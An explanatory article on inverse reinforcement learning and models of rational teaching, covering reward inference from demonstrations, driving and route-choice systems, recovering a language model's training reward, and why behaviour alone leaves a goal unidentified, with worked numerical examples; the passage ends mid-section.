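# Whether models of rational teaching generalise: inverse reinforcement learning, learning from demonstrations, and AI teachers

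## The question and the concepts it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent, called the demonstrator, might be a taxi driver choosing a route or a cook preparing a meal. The observer is usually a machine that will later do the task itself or help with it. In the standard version, the demonstrator simply does the task. Rational-teaching models instead assume a demonstrator who chooses actions or examples based on what a learner will infer from them. To calculate the best thing to show, such a teacher needs a learner model, which is an assumption about how the learner turns evidence into beliefs or behaviour.

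Researchers built most of the theory of rational teaching for people teaching idealised machines that never misapply a rule they are considering. Language models and people can both pick up a task from a handful of examples, but they make mistakes that an ideal learner would not. Machines have also started to teach. Does the theory still work when the real learner differs from the modelled one, or when the machine is the teacher?

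A small recent case suggests that teaching can depend heavily on the teacher's model of the learner. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), one language model sees another fail at tasks and writes procedures for it to follow. A failed inventory task could mean that the student misread the task, missed an item or ran out of permitted actions, and each diagnosis calls for a different lesson. The teacher wrote a procedure that fetches everything in one bulk query when the evidence pointed to the action limit, and a recursive search when it pointed to missed items. When given deliberately false profiles of the student, the teacher produced no usable procedure. But those profiles were extreme, and most of the evidence comes from a single teacher and student pair, so the effect of a mildly wrong learner model remains unknown.

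### Describing a task

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate the idea with golf. An MDP has five ingredients:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation (in golf, the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball);
- a set of actions A (a choice of club and shot);
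- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, which is more spread out for difficult shots;
- a reward function R, which gives a number to each state or action (every stroke costs 1);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. How the ball got into the bunker doesn't affect the next shot.

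A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent acts optimally after that first action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

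"Optimal" is a strong word to use of a person. If the observer insists on it, one careless move can rule out the true reward for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are likelier but any action can occur:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimal. The probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) divide by a parameter λ instead of multiplying by β. They call λ an inverse temperature, but it behaves like a temperature, since larger values make the choices more random.

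The Boltzmann rule is one of several assumptions an observer can make about how a demonstrator behaves. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, list it alongside exactly optimal demonstrators and "soft-optimal" ones, who give up some reward to behave more randomly. Whichever rule the observer adopts, errors in it cause errors in the inferred reward.

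### From behaviour back to a goal

Bayes' rule turns the choice rule round. Suppose the observer has some candidate reward functions, a prior probability P(R) for each, and a recorded path of states and actions. The probability of the path under a candidate is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices, and the posterior is

P(R | path) = P(path | R) P(R) / Σ_R′ P(path | R′) P(R′)

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a probability distribution over rewards because behaviour rarely contains enough information to single out one. They calculate the likelihood of a demonstration by multiplying the probabilities of its individual actions, which requires the demonstrator's policy to stay fixed along the path. This excludes anyone who is still exploring or learning the task.

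Take a grid of three squares by three. A person stands in the bottom-left corner and wants to reach either A, in the top-right corner, or B, in the bottom-right. Each step costs 1 until the person arrives, there is no discounting, β is 1, and the observer starts out thinking A and B equally likely. For someone bound for A, moving up and moving right both begin a shortest route of four steps. Q* is therefore −4 for each, and each has probability 0.5. For someone bound for B, moving right begins a route of two steps (Q* = −2) and moving up makes it four (Q* = −4). The rule then gives e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88, for right and 0.12 for up. If the person moves up, the posterior for A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), about 0.81. The same arithmetic, carried on for a second step, gives:

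| Observed moves | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Up | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Right, then up | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Up, then right | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

Both paths take two steps, end on the central square, and lie on a shortest route to A. But the observer is 81% sure that the goal is A after seeing the path that goes up first, and only 71% sure after seeing the other. Someone who is merely doing the task has no reason to prefer either path, while someone who also wants the observer to learn that the goal is A should go up first. A rational-teaching model is essentially a formula for making that choice.

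The observer's confidence depends on the value of β it assumes. After the single step up, the posterior for A is 65% if β is 0.5 and above 99% if β is 3. An observer who mistakes a careless demonstrator for a precise one will become nearly certain on little evidence. A teacher who is wrong about the observer's assumed β will stop too early or continue longer than necessary.

People seem to reason roughly this way. Baker and colleagues call it inverse planning, which means inferring goals, beliefs or knowledge by asking which of them would make the behaviour sensible. They showed 16 people animated dots moving through mazes and asked which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. While the dot was still rounding an obstacle, people rated two of the goals about equally likely. One step beyond it, their uncertainty resolved, much as the model predicted. Even in a maze this simple, the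 version that best fitted people's inferences allowed the dot to change its goal partway, rather than assuming one fixed goal.

### Copying the policy or recovering the reward

An observer can also skip the reward and fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the more generalisable alternative. In the grid, a cloned policy might contain the rule "from the bottom-left corner, go up", which is useless once someone builds a wall above that corner. A machine that had recovered the goal of reaching A efficiently could plan a way round. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argued that a reward is the most transferable description of a task, since a machine can compute a new policy from it whenever the environment changes.

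That holds only if the machine has recovered the right reward. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and as Lazzati and Metelli stress, they may lead to different behaviour in another environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting loss in small random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 environments with unfamiliar transitions. The score was the worst shortfall in reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. IRL from one fixed environment scored 18.2, worse than plain behaviour cloning at 15.1. IRL that cycled through ten evenly varied environments scored 3.2.

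Much of that gap evidently came from the variety of training environments rather than from the reward, since RIME, an imitation method also trained across varied environments, reached 4.9. The advantage of a reward was clearer when the ten training environments differed from one another unevenly. The best IRL variant, which chose each next environment for the information it would add, scored 12.6 in that setting, against 24.5 for RIME. Cycling through the environments gave 19.6, hardly better than cloning from a single one at 20.0. A recovered reward can therefore generalise better than a copied policy, but only when the demonstrations come from environments that expose the relevant parts of the reward.

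### Inferring goals and inferring knowledge

Bayes' rule also applies when the unknown is something other than the reward. In the grid example, the observer could be certain that the person wants B but unsure whether the person mistakenly believes that the middle square of the bottom row is blocked. Stepping up would be a slip, with probability 0.12, if the person knows the square is open, and the only available move if the person believes it is blocked. If the observer thought the two states of belief equally likely beforehand, seeing the person step up raises the probability of the mistaken belief to 1 / (1 + 0.12), about 89%.

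So the step that looked like good evidence for A looks like good evidence of the demonstrator's ignorance once the observer knows the goal. An observer equally unsure about the goal and the belief gives A a probability of only 57%, barely above the starting point. Inferring a demonstrator's goal requires an assumption about what they know, and vice versa. For their mazes, Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent could see everything.

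For a teacher, the learner's knowledge is often the more useful thing to infer. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes studies in which children demonstrate a toy with 20 buttons, only three of which play music. If the learner knows nothing about the toy, children press all 20, because pressing only the working buttons would suggest that every button works. If the learner already knows that most buttons do nothing, children press only the three that play music. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) formalises the problem. The teacher knows the reward, watches a learner's path through a network, infers which connections the learner knows about and picks one connection to teach.

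### Three senses of "generalise"

A method of teaching or inference can generalise in three separate respects, and success in one is no guarantee of success in another.

A model of rational teaching may generalise across learners, from the learner that the theory assumes to a real one. This can fail in machine teaching, the computation of examples that will lead a specified learner to a chosen target. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, point out that most machine teaching models assume a learner who can check any hypothesis against any example without error. People and language models cannot; either might take 27 for a prime number. If a learner rules out every hypothesis that seems to clash with an example, one faulty check of the correct hypothesis eliminates it permanently, and a teaching set (the examples the teacher selects)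 that would work for an error-free learner fails.

A model of rational teaching may generalise across roles, from a person teaching a machine to a machine teaching a person. Gweon and colleagues warn against blindly applying an account of how people learn from one another to interactions between people and machines, because two people share concepts and expectations that a machine may not have. The teacher and learner may also want different things. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have used assistance games, in which a machine must infer a reward it shares with a person, almost exclusively for humans teaching robots. Their own system coaches people in drone racing, where the learner and coach have different rewards. The learner wants a good lap now and will rely on help to get it,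 while the coach's reward is how well the learner would fly alone. Wang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule for their simulated pilots, with β rising as skill improves. They chose it because it is tractable, and they regard accurately modelling how people behave at different skill levels as an open problem.

It may also generalise from the situations the demonstrator showed to new ones. This is the usual meaning of the word in machine learning, and the one that the comparison of cloning with IRL tested. It matters for teaching because a learner can follow a demonstrated route perfectly while inferring the wrong reward, and the error may not show until the environment changes.

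Ten lines of work bear on these senses. Two mainly concern new situations: systems that learn driving and route choice, and the theory of what behaviour leaves undetermined. Four challenge the assumptions about the learner: the coloured-tile experiments, assistance games, minimal teaching sets and language-model learners. The other four put a machine in the teacher's place: the graph-teaching task, robots that show people their objectives, lessons chosen with a simulated student, and AI coaches and tutors. Those with human pupils also test the learner model.

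## Learning to drive and to choose routes from demonstrations

Most competent drivers would struggle to write down a reward function for driving. They would have to decide how to weigh delay against a safer gap, and both against the nuisance of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive but could not confidently specify such a function. Engineers usually adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating is much easier, which made driving and route choice natural test cases for IRL.

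### Which rewards explain a policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and how every action changes the state. The paper numbers the actions so that a₁ is the one the demonstrator takes in each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and P_a is the table for some other action a. If rewards depend only on the state, the policy's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

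The policy is optimal if, in every state, a₁ leads to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, so that P₁V ≥ P_aV. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this line from the definition of an optimal action. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road can choose either lane at each moment and always chooses the right lane. The matrix condition then reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). This holds whether the driver mildly prefers the right lane or is terrified of the left. It also holds if every reward is zero. The all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

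To choose among the survivors, Ng and Russell used a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows:

maximise Σ_s min_a [(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no |R(s)| may exceed a fixed limit. The first sum favours a large gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. The second penalises large rewards, which pushes the rewards of most states towards zero. In the two-lane example, with the limit set at 1, the objective is 2(R(right) − R(left)) − λ(|R(right)| + |R(left)|). For any λ below 2, the solution is +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. For any λ above 2, it is zero for both. The driver's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one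 λ over another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that both terms are heuristics for what makes a reward a good fit.

Komanduru and Honorio ruled out the zero solution by requiring the demonstrated action to beat the alternatives by a fixed margin and picking the smallest reward that achieves this. That still leaves ties. With a margin of 1, giving the right lane +1 and the left lane 0 is just as small as giving the right lane 0 and the left lane −1. They also considered an observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities. A reward computed from a poor estimate may not make the demonstrated policy optimal in the real environment. The number of observations needed to rule this out grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives, so close decisions require the most observations.

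### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that an observer who only wants to perform as well as the demonstrator can do so without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features φ might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in. The observer doesn't know the weights w, which set the trade-offs between features.

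Under this assumption, everything that matters about a policy fits into a short list of numbers, its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is simply w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every possible w.

A commuter with two features, minutes and turns, shows how this works. Over ten trips between the same two places, the driver chooses among three routes:

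| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Avenue | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Ring road | 15 | 0 | 2 |

Without discounting, the driver averages 12.2 minutes and 1.4 turns. A machine that picks among the three routes at random, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, has the same averages. Both score −15.0 if each minute counts as −1 and each turn as −2, and both score −9.4 if the driver enjoys turns and each counts as +2 instead. The machine can therefore match the driver's score whether the driver likes or dislikes turns, without having to infer which.

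In a realistic task nobody can list the routes, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

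When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection does at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are. A person can choose a policy from the collection, or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features within ε of the expert's. The gap in value is then also at most ε, because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1.

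They proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations both grow only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the chosen features, the loss is proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried rewards. One rival method copied the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrated paths, far fewer than the rival needed. Each path covers only a small fraction of the squares, but it gives usable evidence about which blocks the expert is heading for.

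For the second test, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, and could move between three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then inspected the policies and chose one. For the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first and then preferred the right lane, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%. The match was looser for the "nasty" style, in which the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%.

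In demonstrations of two of the other styles, the collision feature had the same average, 0.06, but the algorithm gave collisions different weights. One driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane, and the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108. The other kept to the middle lane and ignored everyone else, and the algorithm gave collisions only 0.009 and the middle lane 0.813. The weights correctly distinguish seeking collisions from failing to avoid them, although the theory guarantees only the algorithm's performance, not its weights. Abbeel and Ng also had no true reward for any of the five styles, so they could compare only the features and how the driving looked.

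In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues applied the approach to a robotic car in a parking lot and inferred from a few demonstrated paths how to trade off different driving objectives.

### A probability for every route

Matching features has an ambiguity of its own. Suppose the avenue had a twin, a parallel street that also took 12 minutes and one turn. A machine could split its trips between the two in any proportion and still match the driver's averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the distribution over routes with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits least to any particular route beyond what the matching requires. It would divide the trips equally between the twins. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form:

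P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

f(path) is the vector of the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e times as likely.

Fitting θ means making the recorded routes as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the observed feature counts minus those the model expects:

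gradient = f(observed) − Σ P(path | θ) f(path)

For the commuter, both weights start at zero, so the model gives each route a probability of one third. The expected averages are 12.33 minutes and 1.67 turns. The observed averages are 12.2 and 1.4, so the gradient is −0.13 for minutes and −0.27 for turns, and both weights should become negative. The adjustments end when the expected features equal the observed ones.

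With three routes and two weights, we can work out the end point directly. The driver took the avenue three times as often as either alternative, so its reward must be higher than theirs by ln 3, or about 1.10. Comparing it with the back streets gives 2θ(minutes) − 3θ(turns) = 1.10, and comparing it with the ring road gives −3θ(minutes) + θ(turns) = 1.10. The solution is −0.63 per minute and −0.78 per turn, so this driver treats a turn as equivalent to an extra 1.25 minutes on the road.

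A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used a procedure that works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver is expected to take each road. The expected feature counts are calculated from these frequencies. When actions have uncertain outcomes, their method is approximate because it assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

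Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks, recording more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 possible transitions. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then tested how well the model predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

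| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated routes score clearly better than the alternatives. It works poorly for drivers whose choices aren't optimal under any weights. The Boltzmann method, which Ramachandran and Amir also used, applies the choice rule from the grid example at each junction. It favours routes with fewer forks. For example, suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two share their first stretch of road. The Boltzmann method gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

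Learning drivers' preferences evidently improved the predictions more than refining the model of how drivers choose. Switching from the fastest route to the Boltzmann method raised the matched distance by 4.9 percentage points, and switching from that to maximum entropy added another 1.5. Even the best model matched at least 90% of the route on only about half of the trips.

Because the maximum-entropy model gives every route a probability, it can also be used to infer a driver's destination from a partly completed trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did this with the taxi data in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008). The method is Baker and colleagues' inverse planning, applied to a city instead of a maze.

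### When the road changes

A learned reward is supposed to handle changed conditions better than a copied policy. If roadworks add four minutes to the commuter's avenue, a policy copied from the ten trips still takes the avenue 60% of the time. Under the learned reward, the avenue now counts as 17.25 minutes, including 1.25 for its one turn, and each of the other routes counts as 15. The reward therefore predicts that the driver will take the avenue on about 11% of trips and divide the rest equally among the other routes.

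The systems above tested that advantage only in part. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car met traffic that wasn't in the demonstration, but on the same road with the same controls. The taxi model used one set of weights to predict trips to many destinations, but all within one road network. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also covers only the environment in which the machine did the matching. If the environment changes, a policy may no longer produce the same features, and finding a new one requires the true weights, which the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find.

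The roadworks example worked because the commuter was inconsistent. If a commuter took the avenue on all ten trips and was choosing optimally, the penalty for a turn must be at least 40 seconds, or the back streets would be better, and at most three minutes, or the ring road would be. Any penalty in that range fits all ten trips. Once the roadworks start, however, the back streets are better if the penalty is below 75 seconds, and the ring road is better if it is above.

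The first commuter's occasional departures from the avenue gave an exact trade-off between minutes and turns, but only if we assume that the driver chooses routes exponentially less often the worse they are by that trade-off. If the driver took the ring road on those two trips to buy petrol, the trade-off is wrong, and the data on minutes and turns would not reveal the mistake.

Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole range. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples possible rewards roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Finding the optimal policy for every sampled reward would be slow, so PolicyWalk keeps its current policy and changes it only when a new reward makes another action better. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine minimises its expected loss by planning for the average reward in the posterior. If every turn penalty between 40 seconds and three minutes were equally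 likely for the consistent commuter, the average would be 110 seconds, and the machine should take the ring road. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that puts most rewards near zero.

Faster methods have since used PolicyWalk as a baseline. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces PolicyWalk's steps with much simpler computations, which scale better and extend the approach to continuous states.

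Averaging helps little with a feature that never varied in the demonstrations. Suppose the city opens a toll road that takes eight minutes and has no turns. The first commuter's learned reward has no weight for tolls, so it predicts that the driver will take the new road on 94% of trips, even though the driver may refuse to pay tolls at all. A policy copied from the demonstrations would avoid this error because it would make no prediction about a road that wasn't in them.

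A reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly by merely copying the observed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the behaviour. For the commuter, the rewards are ln 0.6 for the avenue and ln 0.2 for each alternative. They explain the ten trips exactly as well as the reward built from minutes and turns, but still predict that the driver will take the avenue 60% of the time after the roadworks. The earlier calculation therefore carried over to the new conditions because it assumed that the driver cares about minutes and turns, while the demonstrations supplied only their relative weights.

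### Estimating rewards now

These early systems used IRL mainly to produce a policy. Current work also treats it as the statistical problem of estimating a trustworthy reward from recorded behaviour, using ordinary tools and as little data as possible.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a method called GenPQR, which first fits a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. The logarithms of the classifier's probabilities form a provisional reward that simply restates the estimated policy. Many other rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so the analyst has to supply a fact from outside the data to choose among them, such as the reward for doing nothing or the average reward across actions in each state. GenPQR then uses regression to estimate long-run values and converts the provisional reward into the only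 one of these rewards that agrees with that fact.

Economists have long made assumptions of this kind when they infer preferences from choices. In the experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that requires a reference action whose reward is known, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew. The outside fact is needed to predict behaviour under new dynamics, but not to compare two policies in the same environment, because every reward that fits the observed behaviour ranks them identically. An analyst who wrongly assumes that doing nothing is worth zero can therefore match all the observed behaviour and still make wrong predictions when the dynamics change.

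Earlier guarantees for IRL had the error shrinking with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data would cut it to about a third. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that, for rewards that are linear in known features, ten times the data cuts the error to about a tenth, whether it is measured as the divergence between the learner's paths and the expert's or as the squared error in the weights. They also proved that, when each action's outcome is certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on that rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

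Their result doesn't require the demonstrator to have visited every state, which makes it far more realistic than guarantees that do. But they count an error in a weight according to how strongly the data bear on that weight, so an error in the weight on tolls is ignored if no demonstration involved a choice about tolls. The reward learned from the commuter could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still be badly wrong about the new road.

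### Recovering a language model's training goal

A language model can also be the demonstrator. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of answers that score well on a reward fitted to people's preferences. Outsiders usually see the answers but not the reward, which Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct in *Learning from Failures*.

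They first made models with a known training goal by training several base models to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the base model and one from the detoxified model, and assumed that the second was better. The reward they fitted is a weighted sum, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but its features are the numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text. Each answer counts as a single action, so there are no routes or later states to consider.

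Standard IRL treats all such pairs alike. Patel and colleagues gave extra attention to pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They added a second weighted sum to the reward, trained it only on these pairs, and required it to separate the two answers by a wider margin. The method concentrates on obvious errors early in training and on subtler ones later. They report that the resulting rewards agreed better with the known training reward than those from standard IRL, and varied less between runs.

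Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, and infer that the answer becomes less ambiguous. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. Detoxification makes toxic answers rarer without improving every answer, so some pairs will be in the wrong order. A correct reward would disagree with that order, and the method would treat the disagreement as a failure to be fixed.

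A more demanding test is to train a new model on the recovered reward. Training produces new answers, so a reward that only ranked the original pairs correctly would be of little use. Patel and colleagues found that training on their recovered rewards reduced toxicity more than training on rewards from standard IRL, and nearly as much as training on the true reward. But reducing toxicity is a fairly narrow goal, and they knew in advance what they were looking for. An auditor examining a commercial model would have to recover many goals at once, with no true reward to check the answer against.

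## Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Every method in the previous section assumed a particular way that the demonstrator turns a goal into actions, such as optimal choice or the Boltzmann rule. But people depart from both in systematic ways. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead, and let irrelevant numbers affect how much they will pay for something. Without such an assumption, behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

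### Three explanations of one commuter

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, mistakes and biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, which is far more than any real observer knows. The observer must then find the right pair (p, R) among all those that produce π.

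Suppose a commuter takes the avenue on dry days and the ring road on wet days. Here are three pairs that produce this policy:

| Commuter | Reward for the usual route | Reward for the other route | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Picks the usual route, whatever the rewards |

The three commuters drive identically every day. But an assistant that took over the driving should keep the usual routes for the rational commuter and choose different ones for the anti-rational commuter. It could do either for the habitual commuter, who wouldn't care which route it took.

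For any planner p and reward R, an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward produces the same policy. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two changes of sign cancel. The habitual planner produces the same policy from any reward, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

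Being cautious doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Watching the commuter in other cities doesn't solve it either, because the rational and anti-rational commuters would make the same choices as each other there too.

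### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

The anti-rational commuter sounds absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy with one short instruction: apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
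2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three pairs in the table with a few more short instructions. For the habitual commuter, these attach a reward of zero to a planner that ignores its input.
3. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing both signs of the true pair also takes only a short instruction, so the true reward and its exact opposite come in pairs of about equal complexity.

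The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Researchers have no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language that would exclude this one. But the instructions are short in ordinary languages, and designing a language around the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

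Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the three in the table. A full description of someone's biases would include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the true pair would still only tie with them.

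Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a similar result for measures that also count a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs in the table. But a mixture that uses a fixed habit in some situations and a reward fitted to the behaviour in others could still meet this requirement. The true pair with both signs reversed could also meet it.

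The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. One such assumption is the Boltzmann rule, which excludes the anti-rational commuter by requiring better actions to be more likely.

Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house against Bob, who bets confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether its decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. For a human Alice, the observer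 would first have to work out what the signals in her brain represent.

A machine's assumption about how rational people are also affects how it interprets its own influence on them. If an advertisement makes people buy a product, a machine that assumes they are rational will infer that they like the product, but one that allows for manipulation could infer that the advertisement overrode what they wanted.

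### What a known planner leaves open

If we assume the right planner, we can rule out the anti-rational commuter, but many rewards still fit the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues classified these rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Skalse and Abate combined that analysis with a study of the effects of assuming the wrong planner in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They let the reward depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour unchanged.

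One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called the potential, can assign any number to each state. Suppose a commuter drives from home to a bridge and then to the office, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the bridge and zero elsewhere. Reaching the bridge adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 10, but one step later, so discounting reduces that to 9 and the two cancel. An observer can't tell whether the driver is indifferent to the bridge or loves reaching it and hates leaving it. The same cancellation happens along any path, so shaping changes the total reward of every path from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(start).

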